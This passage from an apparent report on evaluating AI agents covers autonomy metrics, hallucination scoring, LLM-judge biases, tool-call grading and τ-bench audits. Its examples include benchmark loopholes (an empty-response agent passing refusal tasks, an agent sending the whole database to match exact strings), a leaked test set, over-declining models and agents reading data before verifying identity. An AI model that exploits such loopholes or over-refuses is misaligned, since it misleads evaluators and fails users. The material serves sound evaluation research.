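Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies agents that people are already using. It draws on Claude Code records, in which Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and on 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents on its models. The API calls cover a much wider range of agents, but Anthropic can't link them into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting them.

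In Claude Code, the study measured turn duration, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed.

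Turn duration is a weak proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model or several subagents working in parallel can finish the same work sooner without the user being any more involved. The user population was also changing quickly, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. These durations also can't be compared directly with a time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty in human working time. The measure would be almost useless for the returns agent, which needs only a few seconds to pay a wrong refund with nobody watching. Outside Anthropic, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, but for sessions, which can contain several turns.

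The figures on supervision are more informative. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. In either case, the approval rate alone would make experienced users look much less careful than they are.

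Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It stopped more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Claude may not have asked at the right moments, and some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

Eighty percent of the API tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so actual oversight is probably lower. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

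Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls. The percentage also depends on how many harmless calls surround each risky one. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times before it does anything risky, whereas in the kettle example one call out of two pays out money.

Later data from Anthropic avoid some of the problems with duration. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and examines who made each decision. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to about 10 actions, rising to 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Unlike a duration, a count of actions doesn't fall merely because the model gets faster.

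Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many approvals mean little. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, which would partly explain the high approval rate. Still, the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who considered monitoring more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand.

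*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, to find out whether approvals are a formality. Testers can also plant wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, using software to block the proposed actions before they take effect.

Default settings also affect usage records. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans started in auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions instead of the user. A rise in automatic approval after that date would be poor evidence that users trusted the agent more.

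### Expert annotation

A buyer or regulator may have no access to an agent's code or logs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies on public information, such as documentation, demonstrations and published papers. It describes 30 prominent general-purpose agents, selected from 95 candidates, as they stood at the end of 2025. Each had to be at least level 2 on the user-role scale.

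Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields per agent, including its autonomy level, approval requirements and stop controls. To keep standards consistent, each researcher filled in the same kinds of field for every agent. They tried some interfaces but ran no experiments. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and they had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields. This count is weaker evidence of agreement than Cihon and colleagues' kappa, because the reviewers checked existing answers instead of rating the agents independently. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

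| Type of agent | Number | Typical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 1–2 while a person designs them, 3–5 once deployed |

For a business, it matters whether an agent's autonomy is judged at design or in deployment. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a person sets up the agent step by step, and approval is required by default. Once a change in the company's data can trigger the agent automatically, it may run at level 5.

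Individual products often span several levels. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Claude Code at 1 to 4, depending on the mode. Agents in the same category can also differ in ways that the category's typical levels don't show. Of the five browser agents, they name only two, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, as giving users no way to get involved while a task is running.

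According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of all 30 agents in the Index, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but customers choosing between these products could not have known about those tests.

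Annotations based on documents also go out of date. According to the Claude Code entry, users must approve commands and file edits, but this requirement stopped being the default for many subscribers eight months after the Index's cut-off date.

### The same returns agent under each method

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle multi-item returns, and a clerk must approve any refund above £50 that the agent proposes. The agent runs on a commercial platform, keeps logs and has a maximum number of rounds.

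| Method | Likely result | What the tester could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Middle rating for actions, orchestration and human involvement | Whether clerks read the requests |
| Assisted evaluation, T = 80% | Level 3 | Whether the approval rule is in force at the shop |
| Usage records | 15% of refunds go to a clerk, with the time and verdict for each | Situations that haven't arisen yet |
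| Expert annotation | Up to level 5, if the platform allows refunds without approval | The shop's own settings |

The annotators would assign the highest level because the Index describes the most capable version of an agent that a customer could readily set up, even though the shop has chosen a more restricted one.

The shop has both the code and the logs, so it doesn't need to rely on the platform's documents. It should read the code first, because a month of uneventful logs can't show what the agent could do in an unusual case. It can then check the logs to see whether the controls work. If clerks approved every large refund that month within three seconds, the shop should plant a few wrong refunds among the requests. If the clerks approve those too, the shop should test the agent as though it paid large refunds on its own.

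## Response generators and the quality of an answer

A tester can grade a response generator only on the text it produces. Suppose a customer asks the shop's response generator about returning opened headphones, and the policy in its prompt allows this within 14 days of delivery if the hygiene seal is unbroken. A good reply gives the right rule, adds nothing that the policy doesn't support, and follows the shop's instructions on length and tone. If the policy doesn't cover the question, the reply should say so. A reply can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, so each needs its own score.

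### Scoring the text

The simplest test of correctness is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. If the reference is "14 days", the answer "two weeks" fails. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by the words or phrases it shares with the reference, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns that they often miss factual errors. Suppose the reference is "You can return opened headphones within 14 days". A wrong answer that changes 14 to 30 would get a higher word-overlap score than the correct answer "Yes, if you post them back in two weeks", because the wrong answer keeps seven of the eight words and the correct one shares only one.

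Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the supplied documents support. If the policy supports three of an answer's four claims, the answer's faithfulness is 75%. A faithful answer can still be incorrect. If the shop extended the limit from 14 to 30 days but left the old policy in the prompt, an answer that gives the limit as 14 days is faithful but incorrect.

A small classifier can check faithfulness quickly. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, used one called HHEM to cut an evaluation from 8 hours to 10 minutes, with an accuracy of up to 82.2%. HHEM was weak at detecting small, local errors in summaries, which is a drawback for the shop because an error there may be a single wrong number. Checking shorter segments of text improved detection.

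Programs can check many instructions, such as a word limit. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses fixed rules to score IFBench, a test with 58 kinds of checkable constraint. A reply that follows three of four instructions scores 75% if each instruction counts separately, but 0% if the reply must follow all four to pass. The stricter rule makes sense when breaking one instruction spoils the whole reply, for example by promising a refund without authorisation.

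Other qualities need a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes for a person or an LLM judge to apply. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. One criterion for the headphone question could be whether the reply mentions the seal.

### Declining to answer

Suppose the shop tests its system on 200 policy questions. The system answers 150 correctly, 10 partially and 20 wrongly, and declines to answer 20. The shop then removes the option to decline, and the system guesses on those 20 questions, getting 6 right and 14 wrong.

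| Measure | Calculation | May decline | Must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct ÷ all questions | 150/200 = 75% | 156/200 = 78% |
| Coverage | Answered ÷ all questions | 180/200 = 90% | 200/200 = 100% |
| Wrong share of answers | Wrong ÷ answered | 20/180 = 11% | 34/200 = 17% |
| Wrong share of non-correct results | Wrong ÷ (all − correct) | 20/50 = 40% | 34/44 = 77% |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all | 65 | 61 |

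Researchers call both error shares in the table the "hallucination rate". *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) divides errors by the number of questions answered, while Artificial Analysis divides them by the number of questions not answered correctly. The same system can therefore have a hallucination rate of 11% or 40%.

Accuracy rewards the version that guesses, although it gives customers 14 more wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps to explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating in the prompt that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

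p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. If a wrong policy answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty is 3 and t is 75%. The shop's 20 guesses were right only 30% of the time, so the system should have declined.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested such instructions on four models with 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so the safer version would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the same check improved all four models' scores. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every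 question. Users rarely state a penalty in real life, as the paper acknowledges, but the shop could put one in its standing instructions.

A system can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions. The paper recommends that a model at least tell the user where to find reliable information when it declines. For the shop, this could be a link to the policy or a clerk's contact details.

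Questions with a false assumption need separate tests. A customer might ask how the shop's "headphone guarantee" works when no such guarantee exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that six models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed.

### AA-Omniscience, a factuality benchmark

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) tests factual recall using the net score from the table above. At its launch, the benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer without documents or tools and are told in the prompt that declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer against the reference as correct, partially correct, incorrect or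 not attempted. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct.

Only three of the first 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, the joint highest accuracy, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. A system that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, so the net score should be reported with accuracy.

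The current version has 3,000 questions, after Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%, which suggests that a low rate may reflect often declining to answer more than knowing a lot.

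The net score can also hide a change in behaviour. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The two effects cancelled out, so both models had a net score of about 43.

None of these scores measure whether a model reads a returns policy accurately, because the benchmark tests what models can recall without documents. The shop still needs its own test questions, with answers that a clerk has checked.

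### LLM judges

Clerks can't grade thousands of replies, so testers often use an LLM judge. In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This helps testers choose between two versions of a system, though both answers may be wrong. In rubric scoring, the judge marks a single answer against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that splitting a rubric into yes-or-no questions increases agreement. It also cites studies in which LLM graders gave essays lower marks than people did and penalised minor errors that people discounted. A judge may therefore rank answers much as a clerk would but fail too many of them.

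Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of chatbot answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on it over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are good. Suppose a clerk fails the 20 wrong answers among the shop's 200 results and passes the other 180. A judge that passes everything agrees with the clerk 90% of the time and catches no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

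κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes answers. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.90, so κ is 0. If another judge catches 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly fails 5 good answers, p_o is 0.95, p_e is 0.82 and κ is 0.72. Raw agreement is only 5 points higher for the second judge, although that judge is far more useful.

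*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments. The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement with people but a κ of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 84.9% agreement on three equally common verdicts would give a κ of about 0.77. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, and κ probably includes them, so disagreement about ties may account for much of the difference.

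Their comparison between benchmarks is more convincing. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, so a judge that agrees well with people's preferences may not be able to recognise a correct answer. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, and those judges might do better with it on. Specialist subjects are harder still, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a finding that judges agree with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that need expert knowledge.

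Judges also have systematic biases:

- **Position.** A judge may favour whichever answer comes first or second. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away from that, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Running the same comparison again would not have revealed the bias, but swapping the answers does.
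- **Length.** Earlier studies found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one set of instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that this bias varies between model families, so a correction that suits one judge may not suit another.
- **Self-preference.** Models tend to favour their own answers and those of similar models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the effect at 10–25% and recommends a judge from another family. For some of its benchmarks, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different developers.
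- **Style.** Judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

The bias towards a confident tone is probably the most serious for the shop. The system might reply, "Yes, of course! You can return opened headphones within 30 days for a full refund." This reply is polite, short and on topic, so it passes the instruction checks. A judge without the policy could easily prefer it to a stiff but correct reply that gives the 14-day limit and requires an unbroken seal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that judges often miss subtle factual errors and accept fluent falsehoods. The shop should give its judge the policy and ask it narrow questions, such as "Does the reply give the 14-day limit?" It should also compare the judge's verdicts with a clerk's on a sample with many wrong answers.

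### When judging the answer is enough

A tester might argue that a response generator needs no evaluation beyond its answers, because the answer is the system's only effect, a person reads it before anything happens, few steps between question and answer are hidden, and response time and cost vary little.

The headphone reply can do harm even though it doesn't change an order or pay out any money, because a customer who believes in a 30-day limit may wait three weeks and lose the refund. The harm comes from the text, so a tester can find the cause by grading the text, as long as the grade reflects how much harm each error would do.

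The premise about the reader is weaker. The customer reads the reply before posting the headphones, but customers usually ask because they don't know the rule, and few will look it up afterwards. A human reader is a safeguard only if they can recognise a mistake, as a clerk with the policy open could. If replies go straight to customers, the shop should assume nobody will catch the errors.

Many current models generate long reasoning before they answer, and the user may see none of it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but it makes a lucky guess hard to distinguish from knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a person's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each date alone would have looked like a considered answer. The shop can ask each test question several times and check that the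 prompt contained the relevant part of the policy.

Time and cost also vary, even for identical questions, because models reason at different lengths. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 64 at its "high" reasoning setting and 67 at "max", so a quality score should come with the setting that produced it. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest measuring the time until the first token appears when a customer is waiting in a chat window. The variation is limited because the system writes one reply of bounded length and then stops.

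Grading the text against the policy is therefore nearly enough for the shop's question-answering system, provided the tester repeats questions and doesn't count on customers to spot errors. Each ability that an agent adds undermines one of the premises:

- With tools, the answer is no longer the only effect, because the agent may refund the wrong order and then write a perfect message.
- With handoffs, a person may not read the answer before anything happens, because the recipient can be another agent that acts on it immediately.
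- With planning, much more is hidden between the request and the answer, because the agent may take dozens of steps that the final message doesn't mention.
- With long unsupervised runs, time and cost can vary enormously, because an agent may repeat a failing step all night before anyone stops it.

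## Tool-calling agents and the correctness of calls

When a model's output does more than answer the user, a tester has to check the model's choices as well as its text. A router is the easiest case to score because it makes only one such choice.

### Routers

A router sorts inputs into categories, so testers can score it like any other classifier. Suppose the shop's router handles 200 messages, and a clerk has recorded the right category for each.

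| Right category | Sent to general questions | Sent to refunds | Sent to technical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question (120) | 114 | 6 | 0 |
| Refund request (70) | 7 | 63 | 0 |
| Technical problem (10) | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The router's accuracy is (114 + 63 + 4)/200 = 90.5%. For each category, precision is the share of messages sent there that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's messages that the router sent there. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either precision or recall is low.

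For refunds, precision and recall are both 63/70, so F1 is 0.90. For technical problems, precision is 4/4 = 1.00 but recall is 4/10 = 0.40, so F1 is 0.57. The router misdirects most technical problems, but the accuracy barely reflects this because there are few of them. Macro-F1, the plain average of the three F1 scores, is 0.80 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

Accuracy also needs a baseline. A router that sent every message to general questions would be right 60% of the time. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a router that chooses which of eight models should make a tool call, and can abstain if it predicts that all eight would fail. The router chose a model that got the call right on 78.3% of test queries, compared with 75.6% for always using the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat. It correctly abstained on another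 8.1%, so its accuracy is 86.4% if correct abstentions count. The choice of model mattered on only 59% of the queries, because every model was right on 27% and none was right on 14%. On that 59%, the router scored 87.4% and GPT-5.3-chat scored 82.9%.

### Five questions about a tool call

A tool-calling agent has to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call, and what arguments to pass. The call then has to run, and the agent has to respond sensibly to the result. The metrics in the first two rows below come from Mohammadi and colleagues.

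| Question | A failure in the kettle case | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the request need a call? | The customer asks how long refunds take, and the agent issues one | Invocation accuracy: right decisions to call or not ÷ all requests |
| Did the agent choose the right tool? | It cancels the order instead of refunding it | Tool selection accuracy: right tool chosen ÷ calls that needed one |
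| Were the arguments right? | It refunds £45 instead of £54 | Argument precision and recall |
| Did the call run? | It writes the amount in words, and the payment function returns an error | Calls that ran ÷ calls attempted |
| Did the agent use the result correctly? | The search finds two kettles, and the agent refunds the intact one | Later calls, the final message and the outcome |

To test whether a model makes unnecessary calls, an evaluation needs requests for which the right response is no call. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about traffic laws in Texas when the only related tool searches for lawsuits. The paper compares three fine-tuned models on 240 such requests, and they made needless calls on 17, 11 and 6 of them. In every case, the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request.

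A model that produces no output at all would pass all 240, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out. A score on such requests is therefore only meaningful next to a score on requests that do need a call. A model can also ask the user for missing information. According to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark When2Call tests whether a model can choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and doing neither. For example, if a customer reports a broken kettle without giving an order number, the returns agent should ask for it.

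An agent with hundreds of tools may first have to search for the right one. Mean reciprocal rank, another metric in Mohammadi and colleagues' survey, takes 1 divided by the right tool's position in the search results and averages this across requests. If the right tool comes first for one request and fourth for another, the score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

How the agent uses results is the hardest part to score from the calls alone, because a mistake may only appear several steps later or in the reply to the customer. A result can also contain malicious instructions that the agent should ignore.

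### Scoring several calls at once

Suppose the kettle case requires three calls: find the order, refund £54 and send a return label. The agent makes four. It finds the order, refunds £45, sends the label, and checks how many kettles are in stock, which nobody asked for. Two of the four calls are fully correct, meaning that both the tool and all the arguments are right. Lassiter and Bent give the formulas that a benchmark called MultiCAT-Bench uses:

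- Precision = fully correct calls ÷ calls made = 2/4 = 0.50
- Recall = fully correct calls ÷ calls required = 2/3 = 0.67
- F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 ÷ (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

MultiCAT-Bench computes these for each task and then averages over tasks, so a task with ten calls counts the same as a task with one.

A developer can't tell what to fix from an F1 of 0.57, but separate scores for tool names and arguments are more helpful. The agent named all three required tools and one unnecessary one, so its tool-name recall is 1.00 and its precision is 0.75. The argument score covers only calls to the right tools. If the search takes one argument and the other two calls take two each, the agent got 1/1, 1/2 and 2/2 right, an average of 0.83. The agent evidently can identify the tools it needs but got an amount wrong. If it had cancelled the order instead of refunding it, the call-level F1 would still be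 0.57, but tool-name recall would fall to 0.67 and the argument score would rise to 1.00.

Partial credit makes these scores useful for diagnosis but rather misleading as a headline result, since an agent that paid the wrong amount still scores 0.83. *PluginEval* (2026) gives no partial credit and counts a request as a success only if the agent calls every required tool with correct arguments, so the kettle case fails. The benchmark records the reason for a failure with separate counts for missing tools, wrong arguments and needless calls, and it divides wrong arguments into errors about time, missing arguments and incorrect values.

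The Tool Dexterity Index, which Lassiter and Bent attribute to AlShikh and colleagues, penalizes a harmful call more than a missing one, which none of the previous metrics does. It scores each opportunity to use a tool as +1 for optimal use, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool and −1 for misuse, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If a tester treats the four calls as the opportunities and the stock check as misuse, the kettle case scores (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.

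The index requires someone to decide what counts as an opportunity and what would have been optimal. It also penalises the harmless stock check as heavily as the wrong payment. The shop could set its own penalties based on how serious each mistake is, for example 0.1 for a needless lookup and 5 for a wrong refund.

### Matching a call to a reference

All these scores depend on a grader that can identify a correct call. The simplest method is to compare the call with a reference. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that does this by parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments. A program then checks the name, the arguments and their types. The functions don't have to run, so the method works for thousands of them.

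The developers' package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions of the leaderboard. Version 1 covered single calls and several calls at once, version 2 added functions from companies and open-source contributors, and version 3 added multi-turn conversations. Gorilla, the project behind the leaderboard, announced version 4 in July 2025. Version 4 tests multi-step web searches, memory, and whether a model can handle changes in format.

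A reference answer can't include every valid way to write a call. Agarwal and colleagues found that BFCL's checker rejected a book search because its two keywords were in a different order, and another call because it omitted a page number that already defaulted to the expected value. It also rejected "15 June" because the reference was "15th June". A more flexible checker raised GPT-5.3-chat's measured accuracy only from 84.1% to 86.7% on 2,351 of BFCL's own single-turn tasks, but from 0% to 53% on another dataset, ConFETTI. A shop should therefore test a benchmark's checker on its own functions before using it.

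More flexible matching risks accepting incorrect calls. Agarwal and colleagues' checker accepts phrases whose computed similarity is above a threshold, and such a rule might treat "black kettle" and "blue kettle" as the same product.

The reference may also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of ConFETTI's 506 reference calls. In one of the 71, the user asks about a savings account, but the reference call contains the checking account number.

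### Executing the call

A tester can avoid disputes over wording by running the call and comparing the result. UK Government BEIS's *BFCL* reproduces a BFCL item in which the model must call a function that computes a probability from three numbers, and the grader compares the output with that of the reference call. A call that omits a default value would pass because the function returns the same number.

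Executing calls also lets an agent correct itself. BFCL simulates environments, such as a file system, for its multi-turn tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues scored the state at the end of each turn. Depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of the correct turns included a failed call from which the model recovered. A strict comparison with a list of reference calls could have marked many of these turns as incorrect.

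The drawback of running the calls is that somebody has to provide a working copy of every function. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't do this for most of their queries, which involved thousands of functions, many of them private. The shop has only a few functions to copy, but it would still learn little from seeing that a call ran, because the payment function runs whether the amount is £45 or £54.

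A correct result can also come from a wrong method. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a tax case in which the law grants a $2,000 exemption each for the taxpayer, Alice, and her dependent father, Bob. The benchmark's reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but the total is still $4,000, so the scorer accepts the answer. When Xiao and Cai removed only the double count, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax changed. A tester who ran such a program on one family would think it correct, so each rule needs several test cases in which different mistakes would produce different totals.

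### Inspecting the final state of the database

The most direct check on a customer-service agent is whether it changed the right records. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced this design for customer service. Each of its domains has databases, functions that read or change them, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. Neither model can access the databases directly, so the agent has to use the functions. The benchmark includes the correct database changes for each task, and the customer's instructions are written so that only one outcome is possible.

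*τ*-bench has 115 retail tasks, such as returning a delivered order, and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes if the final database is identical to the expected one and its messages contain all the required information, which a program checks by searching for exact strings. The order in which the agent looked things up doesn't matter. *τ*-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

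Its successor, *τ*²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). The agent can change the account, but only the customer can change a setting on the phone, so the agent has to give instructions and find out whether they worked. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports that the reference solution includes actions by both the agent and the customer in 71 of the 114 telecom tasks.

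Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review the full trajectories of 112 *τ*²-bench trials and 200 BFCL trials. The experts disagreed with 9.8% of the *τ*²-bench verdicts and 20.0% of the BFCL verdicts. Eight of the eleven *τ*²-bench errors were good runs that the benchmark marked as failures. In one of these, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708. The grader still failed the run because it was searching for "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

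In the other three errors, the grader passed bad runs. In one of them, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the conversation to a person without processing either return. The database remained unchanged and the grader had no separate check for the returns, so the agent passed.

The audit tested only one model on each benchmark, mislabels the flight task as retail, and comes from researchers promoting their own benchmark. But the individual cases are easy to verify and don't depend on the overall percentages.

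A database check also misses violations of rules about how the agent reaches the final state. In 17 of the 1,368 retail trials that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined, the agent accessed product information before it had verified the customer's identity. Thirteen of the 17 still received full marks.

Outdated information causes a similar problem. *Global Coherence* describes ten episodes in which a figure changed after the agent had read it. Even with software that checked policy conditions before each change the agent made, the agent acted on the old figure in all ten, and the *τ*² grader did not penalise it. The returns agent could make the same mistake by looking up an order just before a clerk refunds it and then refunding it again.

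An LLM judge that reads the whole trajectory could catch such mistakes, but it also makes errors. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, the experts rejected 30.5% of the verdicts on LiveMCPBench, which relies on an LLM judge. Running the same set-up 23 times produced scores between 57.9% and 76.8%, partly because the judge's model writes new grading criteria in each run.

The shop can make a database check stricter without prescribing every step. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for retail returns by requiring the right order, refund and support ticket, and rejecting unwanted side effects such as a duplicate ticket or a refund for an ineligible item. The shop would still need a few rules for the trajectory, such as requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity before it opens an order.

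### An agent that does nothing

Some *τ*-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may want to change a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. The database should then stay unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty responses would pass all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. Such an agent can't read the policy or look up a ticket, yet it scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

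Zhu and colleagues found a second loophole in the check for exact strings. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, an agent could pass by sending the customer the entire database, because the database contains the required text.

They recommend that a state check accept every final state a successful agent could reach, cover records that should stay the same as well as those that should change, and use a target complex enough that trivial changes can't produce it. These rules don't solve the problem of refusals, where the right result is no change. A tester then has to check something other than the database, such as whether the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it could not help.

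Reporting refusals separately also keeps the total score from being misleading. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 requests, and the policy requires it to refuse 30 of them. An agent that does nothing scores 30%. If the shop's agent scores 80% and all 30 refusals are correct, it handled only 50 of the other 70 requests correctly, or 71%.

### What still separates agents in 2026

Current models have largely solved simple calls, in which the request is clear and the model only has to pick a function and fill in its arguments. Patil and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on 83,814 queries from Glaive, a large and mostly easy dataset. All eight answered the same 74% of the queries correctly, and their accuracies ranged only from 83.9% to 88.5%, although the most expensive model cost fifty times as much per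 input token as the cheapest. A small, cheap model may be good enough for the shop's order search.

The differences grow when an agent has to act on earlier results. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, GPT-5.4 got 77.3% of turns right, and the other seven models all scored below 72.7%. Faults in the test lower these figures somewhat. In 98 of the 1,490 multi-turn records, for example, an error in the setup stopped every model before its first call.

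Scores on the original *τ*-bench tasks are now close to the limit of what the benchmark can measure. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first with 91.9%, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 91.7%. On *τ*²-bench, Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* lists GLM-5 first with 89.7%. If the benchmark wrongly fails about 7% of runs, as it did in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, a flawless agent would score around 93%, and a gap of a point or two between leading models means little.

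Test-set leaks can also distort these rankings. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's scaffold contained examples from the test set.

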